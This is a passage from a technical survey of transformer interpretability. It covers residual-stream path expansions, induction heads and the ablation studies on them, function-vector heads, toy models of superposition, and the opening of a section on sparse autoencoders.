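There is some reason to start with short paths. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had derived the same kind of sum a few months earlier in *Attention is not all you need*. They proved that under certain conditions on the weights, attention layers without skip connections or MLP layers quickly make the vectors at all positions identical as depth increases. They suggested that short paths prevent this when skip connections are present, so a deep attention network would behave roughly like a collection of shallow ones.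 Their work doesn't show which short paths matter for a given prediction.

Fixing the attention patterns also hides the previous-token head's role in the induction circuit. Among the 169 paths, the induction head appears as a single-head path that copies B from position 2. The previous-token head is the reason it attended there, but it is not on that path. Finding it requires expanding the attention score as well. The query and the key are each a sum of 13 terms, so each second-layer head's score has another 169 terms. Researchers later built tools to explain attention scores in large models.

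### Where the derivation stops

MLP layers are the largest gap in this analysis. Their nonlinear function doesn't distribute over a sum, so the contributions of earlier components can't be followed separately through the layer. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. The equations still give each neuron's input as a sum over earlier components, at least in a one-layer model, and they give the direct effect of the last MLP layer's neurons on the logits. Elhage and colleagues thought that going further would require interpretable neurons, and they had found few.

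Layer normalisation is less of an obstacle. It divides the residual stream's values by their standard deviation, but its other steps are fixed, so researchers can merge them into the neighbouring weights. Because the division depends on the input, how much each path contributes varies from one text to the next, which makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

Attention weights depend on the input too. An expansion that holds attention patterns fixed is exact for the text they came from, but the same head may attend to different positions in another text. The QK circuit applies to any text, but converting its scores into attention weights requires a softmax over all positions in the context.

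The algebra proves that a two-layer model can implement induction, but not that training will produce it. Elhage and his co-authors based that second claim on the models they had trained, and the evidence from larger models is separate.

### The framework in current models

The residual stream view is still standard. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers, describes the field as having coalesced around it. But some new models no longer have a single stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces it with several parallel streams, stacked as the rows of a matrix X, and each layer F updates them as

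X′ = BX + C·F(AX)

A mixes the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. In an ordinary transformer, whatever a component adds to the sum stays there unchanged until another component cancels it. Here, every later B mixes that contribution between streams, and the model computes A, B and C partly from the input. The additive view still applies if one also treats these matrices as fixed.

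*Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with 781 million parameters and four streams. The researchers note that most interpretability methods assume one stream and don't transfer directly to models with several. They set two streams to zero, then restored one of them. For one pair, restoring one stream undid 82% of the damage to the model's predictions on average, while restoring the other undid 67%, even though the streams' contents looked similar.

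The split into QK and OV circuits also remains useful, though the matrices are more complicated. Rotary position embeddings, now common, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The QK product becomes QᵀR(j − i)K, where R is a rotation set by the distance between the two tokens, so each head has a different QK matrix for each distance. This makes a previous-token head easy to build. Rotary embeddings also keep position out of the residual stream, as the 2021 models did.

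With grouped-query attention, several heads share K and V but have their own Q and O. Each head still has both products, but all heads in a group read the same key and value vectors from a source token. Latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, computes keys and values from a shared compressed vector. Apart from its position and normalisation steps, this only adds another matrix to each product.

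DeepSeek-V4 changes attention more by merging the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, which serves as both key and value. Only the most recent tokens stay separate, so a head can't attend to one distant token by itself. The proof that induction needs two layers assumed that a first-layer key contains information about only one token. An entry that merges A with the following token B could hold them in different dimensions, so in principle a single layer could match A and copy B. Experiments would have to show whether trained models do this.

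Gated MLP layers such as SwiGLU, used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4, compute each neuron's activation by multiplying two different readings of the stream. The 2021 derivation didn't cover these or the simpler, ungated MLP layers. In mixture-of-experts models, the available paths also vary, because the model selects a few MLP blocks for each token. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, about 3%. In most layers the selection depends on the stream, so researchers have to record it for each text, as they do with attention patterns. In the first several layers, a fixed rule selects the blocks from the token alone, so researchers can work out the selection without running the model.

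## Induction heads in larger models: training curves and ablations

The two-layer derivation shows how a transformer can continue a repeated sequence. It leaves open whether large models contain induction heads and whether these heads cause most of the models' in-context learning, the improvement that comes from the prompt's contents.

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. The first is to compare how well a model predicts tokens late in a text with how well it predicts early ones. The second is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few solved examples. For instance, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo". Much of the disagreement about induction heads comes from treating these measures as interchangeable.

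### A bump in the training loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers. The large models had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one.

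"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by their behaviour because they couldn't be reverse engineered from the weights of models with MLP layers. When the model reads a random sequence of tokens twice, an induction head attends to the earlier copy of the token that should come next (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

Their in-context learning score compares the model's loss at two positions. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. If L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, the improvement is

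L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

An improvement of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

In models with more than one layer, this improvement jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. For the large models, this was 1–2% of the way through training. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a small bump. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

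The models' predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after it had appeared once. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Six arguments, and how far they reach

This coincidence in time, the first of the paper's six arguments, is weak evidence of causation because something else could produce both changes. For example, a model could learn to combine heads across layers during the phase change, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together.

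The researchers therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head learns a number s between 0 and 1 and mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

kⱼ′ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

One change to the architecture lets a single layer match the current token against the token before each source position. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This supports a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning, at least in small models.

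Ablations gave the strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but interactions between heads and MLP layers make it harder to judge how much the heads contributed. The researchers did not ablate the full-scale models.

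For larger models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies partly on examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the definition of an induction head also attended to the right words when translating between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category. The mechanism makes such behaviour plausible, since a head that matches similar representations instead of identical tokens would continue a pattern by analogy. The paper also argues that, because the measurements look alike from small models to large ones, the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same.

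Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Models | Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | They contribute most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports two observations that cast doubt on its in-context learning score. After the phase change, the score was about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for the one with 13 billion parameters, whereas OpenAI had reported with GPT-3 that few-shot ability grows with size. The large models predicted better throughout the text, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score does not count.

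The in-context learning score can also rise when a model gets worse. Removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase it. Suppose damage raises the loss from 4.0 to 5.0 at position 50, but only from 3.6 to 4.4 at position 500, because the extra context makes up for part of the damage. The score, which is the difference between the two losses, then rises from 0.4 to 0.6, although the model predicts both tokens less well.

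### Removing heads from models with billions of parameters

Later work largely confirmed that larger models have induction heads. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan et al., 2022) examined OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from a series Meta released as open counterparts to GPT-3. A small set of its 4,608 attention heads scored well on both prefix matching and copying.

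Bansal and colleagues estimated each head's importance from how strongly the loss on each of 14 language tasks reacts to that head's output. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important, and average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% were gone. The important heads overlapped with the induction heads, to varying degrees. This overlap fits the hypothesis, but the heads were removed by importance, not induction score, so the result doesn't isolate what induction heads do. Removing MLP layers did damage much sooner. With several examples in the prompt, accuracy dropped sharply after about 10% of those layers were removed, so an explanation based on attention heads alone would leave out a good deal.

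Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated induction heads in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98. They replaced the outputs of the top-scoring 1% or 3% of heads with their averages and, as a control, did the same to random heads from the same layers.

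In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. The labels had no natural connection to the patterns, so the model had to learn them from the prompt. In another task, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal.

Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention, attention knockout. They left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. If a head matters because of induction, blocking this pattern should cause much of the performance loss that removing the whole head does.

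| Llama-3-8B with ten examples, accuracy in % | Intact | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair of letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Letter followed by a triple (V D D D) | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| Fruit followed by animal | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

On both letter tasks, removing the induction heads brought the model's accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, and blocking the induction pattern caused most of the same drop. On ordinary language tasks, the models benefited little from examples after the ablation. These results look like direct evidence for the causal claim in fairly large models, as measured by few-shot accuracy. However, the heads with the highest induction scores might also do something else.

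### Function-vector heads

Research from 2023 and 2024 found another mechanism for few-shot learning. Certain heads carry a "function vector", a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the capital". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

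Researchers find function-vector heads by patching. They first run the model on many prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples, and average a head's output over these prompts. Call this average ā. They then shuffle the answers, giving a prompt such as "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", which no longer demonstrates the task. Finally they replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with ā and see how much the probability of the correct answer rises:

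score = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

For instance, if the probability of "Cairo" rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. A high score means the head's output carries information about the task that the shuffled examples don't provide. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. When Yin and Steinhardt added it to the residual stream on shuffled prompts, most of the models they tested recovered most of their normal accuracy.

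Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score shared no heads, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. Ablating a larger group of heads with high induction scores therefore also removes some function-vector heads.

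Yin and Steinhardt first removed induction heads without sparing those that were also function-vector heads. This hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. When they repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing the remaining induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

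The ablations gave different results for the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models got larger. The 2022 hypothesis therefore did better on this measure, which Olsson and colleagues had used, than on few-shot accuracy.

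These ablation studies all used dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token, so the results don't directly cover mixture-of-experts models or hybrid designs that replace some attention layers with other components.

### Copying words instead of tokens

Part of the disagreement may also come from defining induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or other lexical units. When a word has several tokens, these heads learn to attend to the last one, whose representation could already contain the meaning of the whole word.

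Token-level and concept-level induction heads work in parallel. Models need the token-level heads to copy text that they can only reproduce verbatim, such as a string of nonsense tokens, and rely on the concept-level heads for tasks that depend on meaning, such as translating single words. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

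This supports part of the 2022 idea that copying extends to meanings, but separate heads do much of the abstract copying. The standard test uses a repeated random sequence, which has no words for concept-level heads to copy, so it can miss them. Ablating the heads that score highest on that test may therefore reveal little about induction in the broader sense.

### How induction heads form, and what happens without them

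In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained small models on synthetic data, clamping (holding fixed) chosen activations throughout to see how the rest of the model developed. They identified three subcircuits that interact to produce the phase change, and found that its timing depends on the data.

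Interacting parts can produce a sudden change, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the benefit of an induction head is the product of how well its three parts work. If each part works at 10% of full strength, the benefit is 0.1³ = 0.001, so training has little to reinforce. At 50% the benefit is 0.125, and at 90% it is about 0.73.

Induction heads may also develop into other kinds of heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads only after about 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. They never saw the reverse. They suggested that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Alternatively, these heads might perform both functions,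 with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still damages performance, which fits this second explanation less well.

One way to test whether induction is a necessary stage is to suppress it during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, but ignored the loss wherever an induction head could have predicted the token. In "the cat sat, the cat ran", for example, the model reads the second "cat" but isn't trained to predict it, because "the cat" has already appeared. The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

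The method weakened induction but didn't eliminate it. Accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than in a normally trained model. Only one attention head ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps, so the choice of tokens mattered, not just the number.

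Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require producing a new answer, such as naming Egypt's capital. The model trained without copying averaged 19.5% accuracy, and the normal one 20.6%. Function-vector heads still formed and still mattered for performance. An abrupt rise of strong induction heads is therefore not necessary for this kind of learning, although the weak induction that remained might still have helped. The main comparison used one training run per method, but two further runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Accuracy was low, so results could differ on more demanding tasks.

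In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed sequences of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, keeping total computation the same. This increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On standard benchmarks, the 1-billion-parameter models scored about the same with and without the added copying. On simpler tasks, such as choosing or transforming words, the model trained only on natural text did best.

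### Keeping the two measures apart

The experiment on training without copying also helps explain what the loss-based score, L₅₀ − L₅₀₀, measures. In the normal model, the score rose suddenly, as it had in 2022. In the model trained without copying, it got worse over training, even though few-shot performance on tasks with new answers held up. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only tokens that induction couldn't predict, the sudden rise in the normal model disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The jump that first linked induction heads to in-context learning therefore seems to reflect mainly the ability to copy repeated text. The jump is large because natural text contains so much repetition, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can work out a task from examples.

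Few-shot accuracy also mixes different abilities, because in some tasks the correct answer already appears among the examples. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, the normal model scored 39.2% and the model trained without copying scored 9.4%. When the examples never contained the correct answer, the normal model fell to 4.7% and the model trained without copying rose to 18.1%.

When the correct answer was excluded from the examples, the model trained without copying scored 22.1% across all 34 tasks, compared with 15.1% for the normally trained model. This may overstate its ability, because the test resembles its training. Its training loss counted only tokens that didn't complete an earlier pair, so repeating an earlier continuation was always a mistake, just as repeating an earlier answer is in this test. It is safer to conclude that the model kept its ability to produce new answers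 than that suppressing copying improved that ability.

Whether the answer already appears in the prompt may also explain some of the remaining conflict between the ablation studies. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer is always a label, such as "Foo", that appears in the examples, so a model can do well by attending to a similar example and copying its label. Their knockout results suggest that Llama-3-8B does something like this. Induction heads could be essential for such tasks but nearly irrelevant to naming a capital that the prompt doesn't mention.

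Sabry and Belz also found that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, especially in models trained only on natural text. This doesn't show that pure induction heads are responsible, because some of the removed heads may also have carried function vectors. Repeating the label tasks while leaving those heads intact, as Yin and Steinhardt did for their tasks, would distinguish between the two explanations.

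## Toy models of superposition and their predictions

Olah's group used superposition to explain why InceptionV1 spreads its car detector over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They couldn't check this directly, because nobody has a complete list of InceptionV1's features. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the features and training small networks to store them.

### The model and its loss

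Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. Training minimises

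L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i adds to the loss. It reflects that some features help a real network with its task more than others. In the experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature was 30% less important than the one before.

When no feature was ever zero, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it also stored other features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five at every level of sparsity. In a smaller experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features at 0% sparsity, four at 80% and all five at 90%.

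### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With W = (1, −1), the network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reconstructs the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Recovered x₁ | Recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. If each feature is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. A network that drops the second feature is wrong whenever that feature is active, which happens in 5% of inputs.

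In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected error when features are either 0 or 1. If each feature is active with probability p, sharing a dimension between two features gives an expected error of 2p², because both readings are wrong when both features are active. Dropping one feature gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with dropping, and sharing is better whenever p is below one half. The comparison slightly favors sharing, because a network that drops a feature could still guess the feature's average value. That would reduce its error to p(1 − p), or 0.0475, and lower the break-even point to one third.

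The ReLU makes sharing worthwhile. Without it, the reading for x₁ would be −1 whenever x₂ occurred alone, so every occurrence of one feature would cause an error on the other. Shi and colleagues show that even the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains about 95% when p is 5%. Researchers often use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, to search real models for features. A poor probe score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

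In larger toy models, if only feature i is active and has value 1, it adds the following to the loss through another feature j:

Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

This is zero when the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart and the bias isn't positive. A negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap. For example, a bias of −0.2 removes an overlap of 0.2, but it also lowers the feature's own reading from 1 to 0.8 unless the network makes the direction longer.

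### Ignored, shared or given a dimension

Elhage and colleagues next varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the share of inputs on which features are active from 100% to 1%. The trained networks used their single dimension for only the first feature, only the second, or both in superposition, with sharp changes between these outcomes.

The version with values of 0 and 1 shows where the sharp changes come from. If the second feature has importance I, the loss is Ip for storing only the first, p for storing only the second, and (1 + I)p² for storing both. At p = 5%, storing both gives the lowest loss for any I between about 1/19 and 19. At 40%, the range shrinks to between 2/3 and 1.5, and above 50% storing both never gives the lowest loss. When a gradual change in I or p gives a different option the lowest loss, the best weights jump, for example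 from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

Outside researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, but two comments suggest that the exact phase boundaries depend on details of the model. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases. He found that one of the transitions is smooth, and that in one solution both features point the same way, so the network can't distinguish them. Redwood Research found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions.

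### Pentagons and other arrangements

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the stored features formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. Two opposite directions of length 1 get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. Three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other have dot products of −1/2, so each gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In the trained networks, the values clustered at these fractions and a few others, including 3/4 for tetrahedrons and 2/5 for pentagons. Arranging the feature directions resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere.

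The triangle also shows the limits of superposition. When only one of its three features occurs, a decoder can recover it exactly. But if all three occur with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model, and later theory supports this suspicion. Shi and colleagues report that a model with a different loss tends to form one large block of overlapping features, while the original model forms small shapes.

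Correlations between features also change the arrangement. The 2022 networks tended to put features that occur together at right angles. When there wasn't enough room, the networks put these features side by side, and in the tightest cases merged them into one. Features that never occur together went in opposite directions. According to Shi and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which correlated features help to reconstruct each other. Their features formed clusters and circles that resemble structures found in language models. This makes the toy model more realistic, but it doesn't show that language models form these structures for the same reason.

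### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute with the features it stores. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, which could now be negative. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. With dense features, each neuron served one feature. When features were active 1% of the time, some neurons served one feature and others several. At 0.1%, all neurons were highly polysemantic.

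One recurring pattern used unequal weights to compute absolute values. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2), and the network adds half of the result to the output for a and twice the result to the output for b. If a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron outputs 2, which gives the correct 1 for a but 4 for b, which should be 0. If a = 0 and b = −1, it gives the correct 1 for b and only 0.25 for a, which should be 0. Nearly all the interference affects b. A second neuron can remove it by pushing b's output below zero whenever a is positive, so that the final ReLU sets it to zero.

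Theory suggests that a network must be much wider to compute features than to store them. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of logical ANDs, such as "feature 3 and feature 8 are both active". A layer of width m can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with m, but a network of that width, with fixed depth and numerical precision, can compute at most on the order of m²/log m of these ANDs. For m = 1,000, that is roughly 100,000, ignoring constant factors. The limit applies to networks that must handle every possible list, so a network specialised for one list might compute more.

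Hänni and colleagues (2024) described a way to compute ANDs with shared neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, which are 0 or 1, and subtracts 1, so it fires only if at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons that receive both A and B gives an estimate of "A and B". If B and C are active but A is not, only the neurons in this group that also receive C fire, so the average stays low. However, the network width used in the proof grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs, this factor alone is about 25 billion, so the proof doesn't give a realistic size for any real network.

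Hänni and colleagues also showed that the AND of every pair of features can already be read from suitable random networks. Being able to read "A and B" from a language model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model learned to compute it, let alone that the model uses the result.

It is also unclear how readily training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that the network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the rest, and took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target output, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

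Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the corrected task. Under squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. Under a fourth-power loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. Language models are trained on neither loss, so it remains unclear which result applies better to them.

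### What the toy model predicts for real networks

Elhage and colleagues compared the toy networks with what researchers had seen in real ones, and several observations fit:

- Neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can exist in the same layer.
- In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which detect rarer things.
- Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. This would make sense if they distinguish many rare cases, such as "die" in English and "die" in German.
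- A neuron's strongest activations often share one meaning, while its weaker ones are mixed.

Researchers already knew of these patterns, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which have since become common, would have less superposition because they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Comparing such a model with a dense one would test this, if researchers could measure superposition in both.

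The toy model also predicts a problem for anyone who reads a network's weights. In the two-feature case, the full map from inputs to outputs, before the ReLU, is

WᵀW = [1, −1; −1, 1]

The entries of −1 serve no purpose and exist only because the features share a dimension, but they look as though each feature strongly suppresses the other. Researchers call such connections interference weights. In a network with thousands of features, they could outnumber the connections that matter, and a researcher who didn't already know the features might mistake interference weights for parts of a circuit.

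Interference could also make networks easier to attack, since an attacker can change one output by slightly changing many unrelated inputs. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to extend this to real networks, where the same weakness has other good explanations.

All these predictions rest on assumptions built into the synthetic data. Features are sparse, correspond to single directions and, in most of the experiments, occur independently. The experimenters also know the full list of features. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers have found that some quantities in language models vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions, cases the toy model leaves out.

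### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

In the superposition account, neurons become polysemantic because a network has fewer dimensions than features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, proposed a different cause, the random weights a network starts with. Two features may happen to have their strongest initial connections to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both connections. If training also includes noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations, the two features can stay on that neuron even though other neurons are free.

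It needn't be rare for two features to share a neuron by chance. Suppose 100 features each land on one of 1,000 neurons at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so on average about five pairs will share one, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused.

If neurons are polysemantic by accident, retraining from a new random start should change which features share a neuron. If superposition is the cause, the groupings should partly repeat, because networks tend to combine features that rarely occur together. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated the accidental mechanism in simplified networks, so their results don't show how many of a language model's polysemantic neurons arise this way. Both causes could operate in the same model.

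Polysemanticity is also difficult to measure in language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to each class of text in several datasets. In IMDB, a dataset of film reviews with two classes, the two selections overlapped by more than 60%, which the paper describes as a high degree of polysemanticity. But two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30%, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be in both selections even if it responded to nothing else.

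*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a related objection. A neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "financial bank" may be responding to the word "bank" before the model has distinguished between its meanings. The study finds that shared word forms account for most of what the usual measures of superposition detect in neurons, and that only a small remainder is superposition. A model could still store many features in overlapping directions that these measures miss.

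### Superposition and the width of language models

The most direct attempt to apply the toy model's mathematics to language models concerns how loss falls as models grow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a similar toy network on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They controlled the strength of superposition by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights.

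With weak superposition, the network stores the most common features and leaves out the rest, so its loss depends on how often the omitted features occur. If the frequency of the feature of rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and its errors come from overlaps between them. The average squared overlap between many well-spread directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This scaling held for a wide range of frequency distributions, except when common features were far more common than rare ones.

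Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The squared overlaps between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with the formula

L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on model size. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. With this exponent, doubling the width reduces the first term by about 47%.

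This is a limited test on real models. A space with a few thousand dimensions can't hold 50,000 perpendicular directions, so if a model represents every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary, some of the directions must overlap. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so that part of the match would occur even if training hadn't arranged the directions. Neither result shows that the hidden layers store abstract features in superposition.

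The match in the loss exponent is more informative, but wider models usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from processing in those layers, but argue that this part probably shrinks at a similar rate. They also expect depth to matter more for models above 70 billion parameters. A better test of the cause would change the amount of overlap in a language model while keeping its width and depth fixed. If superposition drives the scaling, the loss should change as the toy model predicts.

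## Sparse autoencoders applied to language models and back to InceptionV1

Experiments on toy networks in 2022 suggested looking for directions instead of neurons. If a layer stores many rarely active features in overlapping directions, each of its activation vectors is a sum of a few of those directions. With enough activation vectors, it might be possible to work out what the directions are. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that finding them is equivalent to an established problem called sparse dictionary learning.

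Anthropic's researchers had also tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up. Even when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. Suppose a model has one neuron and must deal with four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The remaining option was to train an ordinary model and take its activations apart afterwards.

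### How a sparse autoencoder works

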